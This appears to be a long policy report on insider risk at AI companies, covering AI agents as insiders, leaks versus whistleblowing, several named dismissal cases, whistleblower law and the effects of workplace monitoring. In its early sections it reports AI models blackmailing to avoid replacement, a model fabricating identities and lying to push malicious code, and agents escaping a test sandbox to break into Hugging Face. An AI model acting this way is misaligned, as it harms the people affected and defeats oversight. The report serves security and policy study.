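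Calling an AI agent an insider is useful if it makes a company list its agents, what each can access and who is responsible for it. A company that treats them only as software may give an agent permissions it would never give a new recruit. One objection to the label is that engineers and ordinary security teams already deal with faulty software, and that "insider" encourages people to imagine a resentful employee. Martin and Mercer share some of this worry and warn against careless comparisons between humans and AI.

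Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The damage may be the same, but the causes and remedies differ. Most of their examples of sabotage, blackmail and similar conduct come from research settings, and they acknowledge that models might not behave the same way in real use.

### What carries over from personnel security

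Least access, the rule that insiders can reach only what their current task requires, also applies to AI agents. An agent repairing a web page does not need to read model weights, and its permissions can expire when it finishes. Companies will be tempted to grant more access because, as Martin and Mercer observe, they deploy AI for its ability to process large volumes of information.

Companies can also put AI agents on probation, as they do new employees, by starting them on work where mistakes would do little harm and widening their permissions as good results accumulate. But probation has to begin again whenever the model changes. Employees rarely change abruptly, while an agent may run on a different model after an overnight update. Martin and Mercer warn that companies may test an upgrade less thoroughly than they tested the original system.

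Continued evaluation is in some ways easier with AI agents than with staff, because a company can run thousands of tests on a model in the time it takes to interview one employee. But good results may be weaker evidence of safety than they appear. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test tasks without a harmful action, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's true rate of harmful actions is below one in 1,000. With that record, an agent that performs 100,000 tasks a day could still take up to 100 harmful actions daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

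Background checks work less well for AI models than for staff, because a model has no former employers or criminal record. Martin and Mercer propose substitutes, such as the model's reputation among users, its training data, and its model card, a document in which the developer describes the model and its test results. These may help a company that buys a model, but they help less when a frontier developer uses its own newest model, which has no outside users yet and whose model card the developer has to write itself.

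Fear of punishment may restrain an employee who could lose a career or go to prison. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the equivalent sanction for AI, but nobody has shown that decommissioning one agent makes another behave better. In early 2025 they thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner was about to decommission it. Later that year, in simulated tests by Anthropic, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The threat of decommissioning might therefore make agents behave worse, at least in situations like those tests.

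Some employees stay honest because they like their colleagues or believe in the work, but a company cannot count on that kind of loyalty from an AI agent. An agent may follow its instructions reliably, but the instructions can come from the wrong person. Martin and Mercer report that models trained to follow instructions closely tend to be easier to manipulate.

Base rates also work differently for agents. A company with 5,000 employees might have five harmful insiders, but if it runs 5,000 copies of one model, a flaw in that model is present in every copy, even if it rarely shows. A human saboteur's colleagues might notice odd behavior that another copy of the same model may not. However, engineers who find the flaw can withdraw or correct every copy at once.

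### Whose action the log records

Many agents work through an employee's account. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to free some disk space and goes home. At two in the morning it deletes an old dataset that another team still needs, and the log records the deletion under Ruth's account. Behavior analytics may flag her for the unusual activity and hour, and an investigator who doesn't know about the agent could mistake the result of a vague instruction for sabotage. A saboteur could exploit the same confusion by blaming an agent for something he did himself.

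The remedy is to give each agent its own account, linked to the employee who started it, and to keep the instructions it received. An investigator can then compare what Ruth asked for with what the agent did. If she told it to delete that dataset, she is responsible, just as Tian is responsible for running a program that he says GPT wrote. If she asked only for disk space, the agent is faulty, and perhaps she should have been more careful.

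Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could have checked the work. Martin and Mercer point out that there is no agreement about who should answer for an AI's actions. A company can make a named employee responsible for each agent. But if an agent takes thousands of actions a day, the employee can't review them all, so naming her may only decide in advance who gets blamed.

### When an AI persuades an employee

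An agent that lacks permission to do something harmful may still persuade an employee who has permission to do it. Levy and colleagues describe a case from late July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to propose and endorse the change, emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval, and gave false reassurances when a user asked questions. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The people involved were vigilant, and the attempt failed.

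This shows that a leading model will sometimes try to manipulate the person who guards a system, but a single failed attempt doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed. The maintainer had no prior dealings with the model. An engineer at an AI developer might be easier to persuade because she uses the company's assistant every day and it is usually right, or harder because she can test the code herself and ask the colleague who supposedly endorsed it.

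Levy and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying how often a dangerous decision comes up, the chance that the person makes the harmful choice, and the damage that follows. The chance of persuasion depends on whether the AI discusses the decision with the person, whether it tries to mislead, and whether it succeeds. Suppose a developer's engineers discuss 10,000 sensitive decisions a year with an AI. If it tries to mislead them in one case per 1,000 and succeeds in 5% of those cases, the company should expect one harmful decision every two years. Nobody has good estimates of these rates for work inside an AI developer. Research on AI persuasion has mostly measured changes in opinion, which may be a poor predictor of whether an engineer will approve bad code.

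Experts disagree about which insider threats pose the greatest risk. Levy and colleagues showed eight researchers five scenarios set at an AI developer, including a security analyst who suppresses important alerts and a lead security engineer who helps an AI take model weights out of the company. The typical rating for four of the five was at least "realistic". But when the researchers ranked the scenarios by risk, nearly every one came first on one list and last on another. Although eight people are too few to establish which scenario is riskiest, their disagreement suggests that a developer should not concentrate on just one.

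A developer can require agents to identify themselves in every message, which makes an invented colleague easier to spot. It can also have a second reviewer judge a sensitive change without reading the agent's arguments for it. An engineer who realizes that an agent has misled her can help most by reporting it at once, while there is still time to undo the change. She is more likely to report it if the company doesn't treat her as a saboteur.

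## Telling leaks from whistleblowing

The same employee can be both a leaker whom security teams look for and a whistleblower whom lawmakers protect. A company that punishes every unauthorized disclosure will therefore punish some people for reporting real dangers, but if it excuses anyone who claims a good motive, thieves will claim one to avoid punishment.

### Three categories that overlap

A leak is any disclosure of confidential information without permission, whether it reveals a launch date or proof of a crime.

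Whether a disclosure counts as whistleblowing depends on what is disclosed and who receives it. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined a whistleblower in 1985 as a current or former member of an organization who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on them. Many researchers use this definition, which doesn't require the practice to break any law. That matters in AI because few laws cover the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

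A protected disclosure is one that the law forbids an employer to punish. Protection depends on what the employee discloses, who receives it, and whether she reasonably believes it shows the kind of wrongdoing or danger the law covers. She can still be protected if she is wrong about the facts, as long as her belief was reasonable.

| What an engineer does | Leak? | Whistleblowing? | Protected under US law? |
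|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a blogger when a product will launch | Yes | No | No |
| Tells her manager that the company misreported a safety test | No | Yes | Often |
| Tells the state attorney general the same thing without permission | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Tells a journalist the same thing | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Resigns and criticizes the company in public, revealing nothing confidential | No | Arguably | Rarely |

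Motive matters less than people tend to assume. An engineer who resents her manager can still report a real danger, and under most whistleblower laws her protection depends on what she believed, not on why she reported it. An engineer who posts training code online in a sincere attempt to warn the public has no such protection, and a rival can use the code regardless of her intent.

### One log entry, three explanations

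Suppose a safety researcher copies 300 evaluation files to a personal drive and resigns a week later. The files contain an unreleased model's safety test results, which show what it can do and which attacks get past its safeguards. She could be a spy who wants those results, an employee changing jobs who wants to reuse the tests, or a whistleblower whose files contradict what the company has told the public.

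If nearly all the files an employee took concern one test that the company misreported, she is more likely to be a whistleblower. But a whistleblower who expects to lose access at any moment may take everything she can find, and a careful spy may take very little. Where she sent the files can also help, since a law firm's upload page suggests a different purpose from an address at a rival company.

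The best evidence of whether a suspected leaker is a whistleblower would be her messages to a regulator or a lawyer, which the company has the least justification for reading. An investigator who opens them may clear her of theft, but he also learns that she is a whistleblower. If he tells her managers, they have a reason to retaliate.

Suppose 60 departing employees copy a batch like this each year: 56 for a new job or as a record of their work, three to report wrongdoing, and one for a foreign state. A company that treated all 60 as spies would be right about one and wrong about 59, including three whistleblowers. These numbers are invented, but whistleblowers can outnumber spies even when whistleblowing is rare.

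The company can protect its files without determining why an employee took them. It can ask her to give the drive containing them to her own lawyer, who promises to keep the files secure and share them only with the authorities. A whistleblower loses little by agreeing, but a spy or someone taking the files to a new job can no longer use them.

A researcher who copies 300 files may be acting unlawfully even if she is a whistleblower. Mary Cafasso copied about eleven gigabytes of data from a General Dynamics subsidiary while preparing a fraud case against it. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the company's claim that she had broken her confidentiality agreement, because she had taken far more than her case could justify. The researcher would be in a stronger position if she could explain why she needed each file.

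### The employer's argument

An employer can defend a strict rule against disclosure by arguing that AI developers need secrecy, that individual employees can't judge what is safe to release, and that the company provides internal channels for concerns. On this argument, an unauthorized disclosure is a breach of trust whatever the motive.

Companies have good reason to keep model weights and training methods secret, but less reason to conceal a failed safety test or an ignored warning. They often mark these confidential too, even though disclosure may damage the company's reputation without making anyone less safe. Still, one document can contain both kinds of information. An evaluation file that proves the company misled the public may also show how to make the model help with an attack.

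Letting each employee decide whether to publish a dangerous file becomes riskier as more employees hold it. If 100 employees have the file, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, there is a 63% chance that at least one will publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. But executives can misjudge too, and they have a financial and career interest in the decision. The argument also applies mainly to publication, because an employee who sends the file to a regulator leaves the decision about publishing it to someone else.

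Internal channels help only if they reach someone willing and able to act. Reuters' sources said OpenAI's executives heard security warnings for years and put speed first. A complaint can also end up with the person it is about. An employee who skips a working channel has a weak excuse for going outside the company, but she can't easily tell in advance whether the channel works.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too broad, because the law forbids companies from treating every unauthorized disclosure as a breach. The argument makes a convincing case against publishing a training method, but a much weaker one against giving officials evidence that the company has broken the law.

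### The right to warn

In 2024 a group of AI researchers publicly challenged this argument. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

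In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* (2024) reprinted in full. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

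The signatories asked AI companies to commit to ending agreements that forbid criticism over risks, supporting open criticism by staff, and setting up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

The last commitment is the most contentious, since it leaves employees to decide when a process has failed. The signatories limited it by saying that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. That gives a company an incentive to build a good process, but it doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse, because one frustrated employee out of a hundred can still conclude that the process has failed.

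The letter described no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) discussed what the signatories had left out. Including the details that would have made their warning more persuasive might also have broken the agreements they were complaining about.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, but it was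 not clear at first what either man was accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important algorithms. He showed it to colleagues and some leaders. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he also sent it to members of the board. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so and told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

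The leak involved a different document, which contained ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in the future. Aschenbrenner said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He said he was told that he would have received only a warning for this if not for the security memo.

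The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8* (2024), concluded that if Aschenbrenner's statements were true, OpenAI had fired him for whistleblowing and had admitted it. Mowshowitz added that he had seen no denial. Before Aschenbrenner was fired, investigators asked him about his views on security, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he did during the attempt to remove Altman. These questions were not obviously relevant to finding out who had sent a document to three researchers.

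A month later, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including of an earlier hack that she said the company had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. That hack may not be the incident that prompted him to write to the board.

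Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns, and he admits sharing a separate draft with outsiders. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for sharing it if he had never written to the board. The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees who sent similar drafts to outsiders. If it only warned them, his account would be much more credible, and if it fired them too, OpenAI's account would be. OpenAI has not published how it handled such cases. Izmailov's case adds little, because he has not given a comparable public account.

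### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The 2026 dispute began with a security failure that OpenAI disclosed in July. Its agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from the evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. METR published a detailed report in late August.

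The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation, Balesni also worked on it, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that the three had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depends on, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

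A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each described a different reason for dismissal.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not specify what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He added in the letter that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

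Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow their reasoning. The letter said he had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

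Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it but IT didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

OpenAI rejected the charge of retaliation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question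 the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment on the firings.

OpenAI also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including that OpenAI keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

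OpenAI's statements are too general for an outsider to test. It may have good reasons for this, since details could expose more confidential information, embarrass other employees or weaken its position in a lawsuit. The three researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct, and their explanations cover only the accusations they say they heard. If there were repeated violations, as OpenAI says, Korbak's single conversation about METR may not fully explain why he lost his job. But when a company tells people the reason only in conversation, they have difficulty answering it, and their colleagues can easily suspect the worst.

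Wang's account would be the easiest to check. If it is accurate, the records should include her requests to IT and a message to the executive a few minutes after she opened the email. Her access would then be a case of privilege creep, like Ruth Pell's forgotten permission to read weights, except that Wang had asked the company to fix it. If the records show her opening many of the executive's messages over several weeks, OpenAI's decision would be easier to defend.

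A leak to the press may be part of the background. On September 1 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitoring. The three researchers said they were not the source and had no reason to be, because the article had undermined their own work on limiting models that people can't monitor. That argument is plausible but doesn't prove they weren't the source. They also said they had heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

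They warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can add to the public record, though in this case only because OpenAI gave them access.

Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter does not bind OpenAI. No lawsuit or agency complaint over the dismissals is publicly known, so no court or regulator is known to have examined the evidence.

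### Jacob Coxon at Anthropic

Employees can also warn the public without disclosing documents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the two companies were racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement.

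New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin then invited Coxon to testify on October 5 as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A CBS News video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", apparently Coxon, said he was doubling down on his warning.

Coxon is a whistleblower in the broad sense, but he is not known to have leaked anything. His public warnings were mostly judgments about where the technology is heading and how the companies are behaving. An insider risk program has no legitimate interest in that kind of speech, although it may reasonably check whether someone who resigns in protest has taken files. Listeners can take Coxon's opinion seriously because of where he worked, but they can't check it against anything inside the company.

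### What the law protects

No single US law covers everyone who reports a danger at an AI company. As of December 2026, an employee has to find a law that fits her job, what she knows and whom she tells.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
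| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A violation of any law or regulation | Government agencies, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager or a public body |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the EU's AI Act | The company or an authority, and the public in limited cases |
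| Federal trade secret immunity | Employees and contractors | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud or a violation of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a manager |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule matters most in cases like Aschenbrenner's, where the employer has a legitimate complaint but may also have another motive.

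*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who SB 53 covers. An engineer who builds training systems and notices a danger may not be covered because assessing risk isn't her job. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk. She may lack protection when she reports conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is what the "right to warn" signatories feared most.

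Neither California law would clearly have protected the disclosures in OpenAI's two disputes. The three outside researchers in Aschenbrenner's case and METR are not on the list of protected recipients. A memo to the board like his would be more likely to be protected today, because the safety framework that SB 53 requires must cover the security of model weights. Its writer would still have to show that they were a covered employee or that they reasonably suspected a violation.

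New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is broader than SB 53 in that it covers dangerous but legal conduct regardless of the employee's job. Employees are normally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

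The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. An employee can report directly to an authority, and she can go public if the authorities fail to act within a set time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or that reporting to them would bring retaliation. The directive is therefore closer than any of the US laws to the fourth commitment in the "right to warn" letter. It helps staff in Paris or Dublin more than a researcher in San Francisco, whose dismissal would normally fall under American law.

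The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could fill some of the American gaps. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, or a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology. The last category closely matches Aschenbrenner's memo. The bill would cover reports to federal agencies, Congress and managers, but not to the press or to evaluators such as METR. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand it.

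Since 2016, employees have also had immunity from trade secret liability when they give a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't protect their jobs or excuse breaking into a system to get the file, and it doesn't apply if they suspect a danger but no violation.

Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act is about fraud, so it doesn't protect an employee who simply thinks a model is dangerous. But if Anthropic told investors that it follows a safety policy, and she reasonably believed this was materially false, she could report it as possible securities fraud. She may also receive 10% to 30% of the penalty if information she gives the Securities and Exchange Commission leads to sanctions above $1 million. A separate commission rule forbids companies,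 listed or not, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the commission. Whistleblowers cited federal protections of this kind in a July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements.

### Safeguards for leak investigations

Even a good law does little for an employee who can't prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Companies can reduce this problem by changing how they receive concerns and investigate leaks.

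A channel for concerns should be outside the security team, because the people who hunt for leakers shouldn't also learn who has complained. SB 53 already requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, to update them monthly, and to inform directors at least quarterly. A report sent over a monitored network may not stay anonymous, so a company can host the channel with an outside provider and tell staff to use their own phones. It can also open the channel to all employees and contractors, which the law doesn't require. However, anonymous complaints are harder to investigate, and some will be malicious.

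Independent review matters most before investigators open a named employee's messages. The investigators would first write down what leaked, who could have had it and why they suspect this employee. A reviewer outside the security team and the employee's management would then check whether she had recently raised a concern. If she had, someone with no stake in that concern would decide the case. An outside lawyer could be the reviewer, but one who reports to the chief executive is not very independent, so the board should choose the reviewer and set the fee.

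A real thief could destroy evidence during a review. While the reviewer works, the company can copy the logs and suspend the employee's access but keep them on full pay, which limits the harm to both. The company should then give the employee written reasons and a chance to reply before it decides. In the OpenAI cases, Wang could have pointed to her requests to IT, and the three researchers could have answered the rumor about the memo.

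A reviewer who sees every case can also notice patterns that no single employee could prove. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff in a year, but dismisses three of the 20 people who raised safety concerns. If those 20 faced the same risk as everyone else, there would be less than a 1% chance of three or more being dismissed. That would be a good reason to reopen the three cases, though it wouldn't prove retaliation, because people in conflict with their managers may be more likely both to raise concerns and to break rules.

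Without limits on searches, a leak investigation can also collect whistleblowers' messages. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began monitoring the computers of scientists it suspected of leaking confidential information about medical devices. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the software captured their keystrokes and screens, and that the agency had collected their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. That year the office that handles federal whistleblower complaints warned agencies that deliberately monitoring such messages could count as retaliation. The case comes from government, but AI developers can buy similar software.

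A developer can program its monitoring tools to hide messages to regulators, lawmakers and employees' own lawyers from its analysts. A thief could exploit this by sending secrets to an address that only looks official. To prevent that, the independent reviewer could check the address and the size of the attachments without reading the message. Analysts could still see the employee collecting the files beforehand, so the developer also needs the review of investigations.

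Korbak and Balesni's cases show why companies need written rules on talking to outside evaluators. The rules would state who may speak to each evaluator, what kinds of information they may share, which channel they should use, and who answers questions when the rules are unclear. During an urgent investigation, that person would have to answer within a day or so, or staff would go back to guessing what is allowed. A new restriction would apply only to conduct after the company announced it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such clear rules, and its research leader said the company agreed with their recommendations.

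Such rules would also protect the company, since an employee who shared a forbidden file could no longer say the policy was unclear. But if every conversation needs approval, an evaluator will hear only what management wants it to hear. A developer can avoid this by letting evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements interview staff privately. An employee could then tell METR that a safety test had failed without first asking permission from the manager who ran it.

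## What monitoring does to staff and to research

Nearly all the people an insider risk program affects are honest. How it affects them depends largely on whether the company relies on monitoring or on access restriction. Monitoring means observing what people do, for example by logging their messages, searches and file use, while access restriction limits what they can reach. According to Constantin, Anthropic monitors its staff for insider risk, while Meta keeps other employees out of its Superintelligence Lab's building.

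Monitoring may make researchers hesitate to ask awkward questions in writing about a colleague's results, even though they can still read them. Compartments leave researchers free to write what they like, but someone outside one may spend a month on an experiment that a colleague has already seen fail. In practice the two measures overlap, since an electronic lock usually records who opened the door. But a company can restrict access without observing much, for example by capping outgoing data, which requires counting bytes but not reading messages.

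No known study has measured the harm monitoring does to staff or to research at a frontier AI developer. The evidence comes from call centers, online labor markets, universities and weapons laboratories.

### Stress, performance and rule-breaking

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, but mostly monitoring meant to measure performance rather than catch spies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled results from 70 independent samples, expressing each as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

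| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and similar behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that roughly 55.5% of monitored staff had above-average stress, compared with 44.5% of the others.

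Monitoring may not have caused even that difference. Field studies, most of which compared employees without assigning anyone to be monitored, found a correlation with stress of 0.16. Laboratory studies, nearly all of them experiments, found no correlation. A few minutes of monitoring in a laboratory may be too short to cause stress, or employers may tend to monitor jobs that are stressful anyway, such as call-center work.

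A second team reached similar conclusions from much of the same literature. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 73 samples with 17,512 people and found that surveillance correlated with more stress (0.19) and slightly better performance of core tasks (0.11). Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that the team's 2022 meta-analysis of more than 23,000 people found no link between monitoring and performance, but still found more stress, whatever the type of monitoring.

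The result on rule-breaking is the most awkward for an insider risk program. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, so the correlation could mean that employers monitor places where people already break rules. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) tried to establish whether monitoring causes rule-breaking or the reverse. Their survey of more than 100 American employees found that monitored staff were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment, but this was again only a correlation. They then gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

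Thiel and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. In their surveys, monitored participants were more likely to say that whoever oversaw the surveillance was responsible for how they behaved. The experiment is stronger evidence of causation than the survey, but cheating on a short task is very different from stealing model weights, which could lead to prison. Siegel and colleagues' total includes work by Thiel's team, so the two findings partly overlap.

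Some monitoring reduces the conduct it targets. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. The theft that the software could identify fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7%. *The Invisible Eye* linked more frequent monitoring to better task performance in two field studies of employees, mostly in call centers. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero by using headbands that track brainwaves. The magazine also describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more.

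Employers could define exactly what they were looking for when they monitored waiters for theft and miners for fatigue, but they can't do this for research secrets. An AI developer that scans code for passwords can be similarly exact, but one that scores every researcher for unusual behavior can't, and its staff can't easily tell which behavior it wants them to avoid.

Any deterrent effect may also fade. Cornelius König, a co-author of the Siegel meta-analysis, told Scientific American that workers may improve briefly under monitoring but then get used to it and return to their routines. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), he suggests the average effects are small because monitoring has opposing effects that cancel out. An average near zero could therefore hide harm to some employees and benefits to others.

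These samples differ from an AI developer's staff. Half the studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and many field studies took place in call centers, where employers can count calls. A researcher's output is harder to count, so monitoring may do less to improve it. Security monitoring might cause less stress than performance monitoring because nobody grades the employee, or it might cause more because an alert can lead to dismissal or a police inquiry.

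### Whether people fall silent

A small rise in stress may matter less to an AI developer than a fall in the number of problems its staff report. Most of the evidence on whether monitoring silences people comes from studies of government surveillance of the public.

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by about 20%, according to a study by Jonathon Penney. The writers' organization PEN America surveyed 520 American writers that year, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Penney measured what people did, but his data can't rule out other causes for the drop. The survey relied on what worried writers said about themselves.

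In an experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government might monitor their online activity and then asked whether they would discuss American airstrikes on Facebook. The reminder made some participants less willing to voice a view they thought was unpopular, mainly those who considered surveillance justified. If the same is true at an AI company, employees who support the insider risk program might censor themselves most.

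Monitoring can also lead workers to hide useful knowledge. Ethan Bernstein studied a mobile phone factory in China where workers had found faster methods but hid them when managers were watching to avoid having to explain them. When he put curtains around some of the production lines, hiding the workers from managers but not from one another, output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. A research team that tries odd ideas before it can defend them might benefit from the same kind of privacy, though assembling phones is very different work.

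There is little direct evidence from AI companies about the effects of monitoring. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, but that is an effect of dismissals rather than monitoring. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their companies, which is hard to reconcile with general silence. However, elite researchers can find another job within days. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer has more to lose, and if she keeps quiet, her silence will go unreported.

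### What compartments do to research

Compartments reduce the number of people who can spot a mistake. Suppose 60 researchers can read the results of an experiment, and each has a 5% chance of noticing an error. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice it about 95% of the time. If only six people can read the results, the figure falls to 26%. A small group can make up for this by reading more carefully. Six readers who each had a 40% chance would do about as well as the 60. A company that creates a compartment therefore needs to give the people inside it time to check one another's work.

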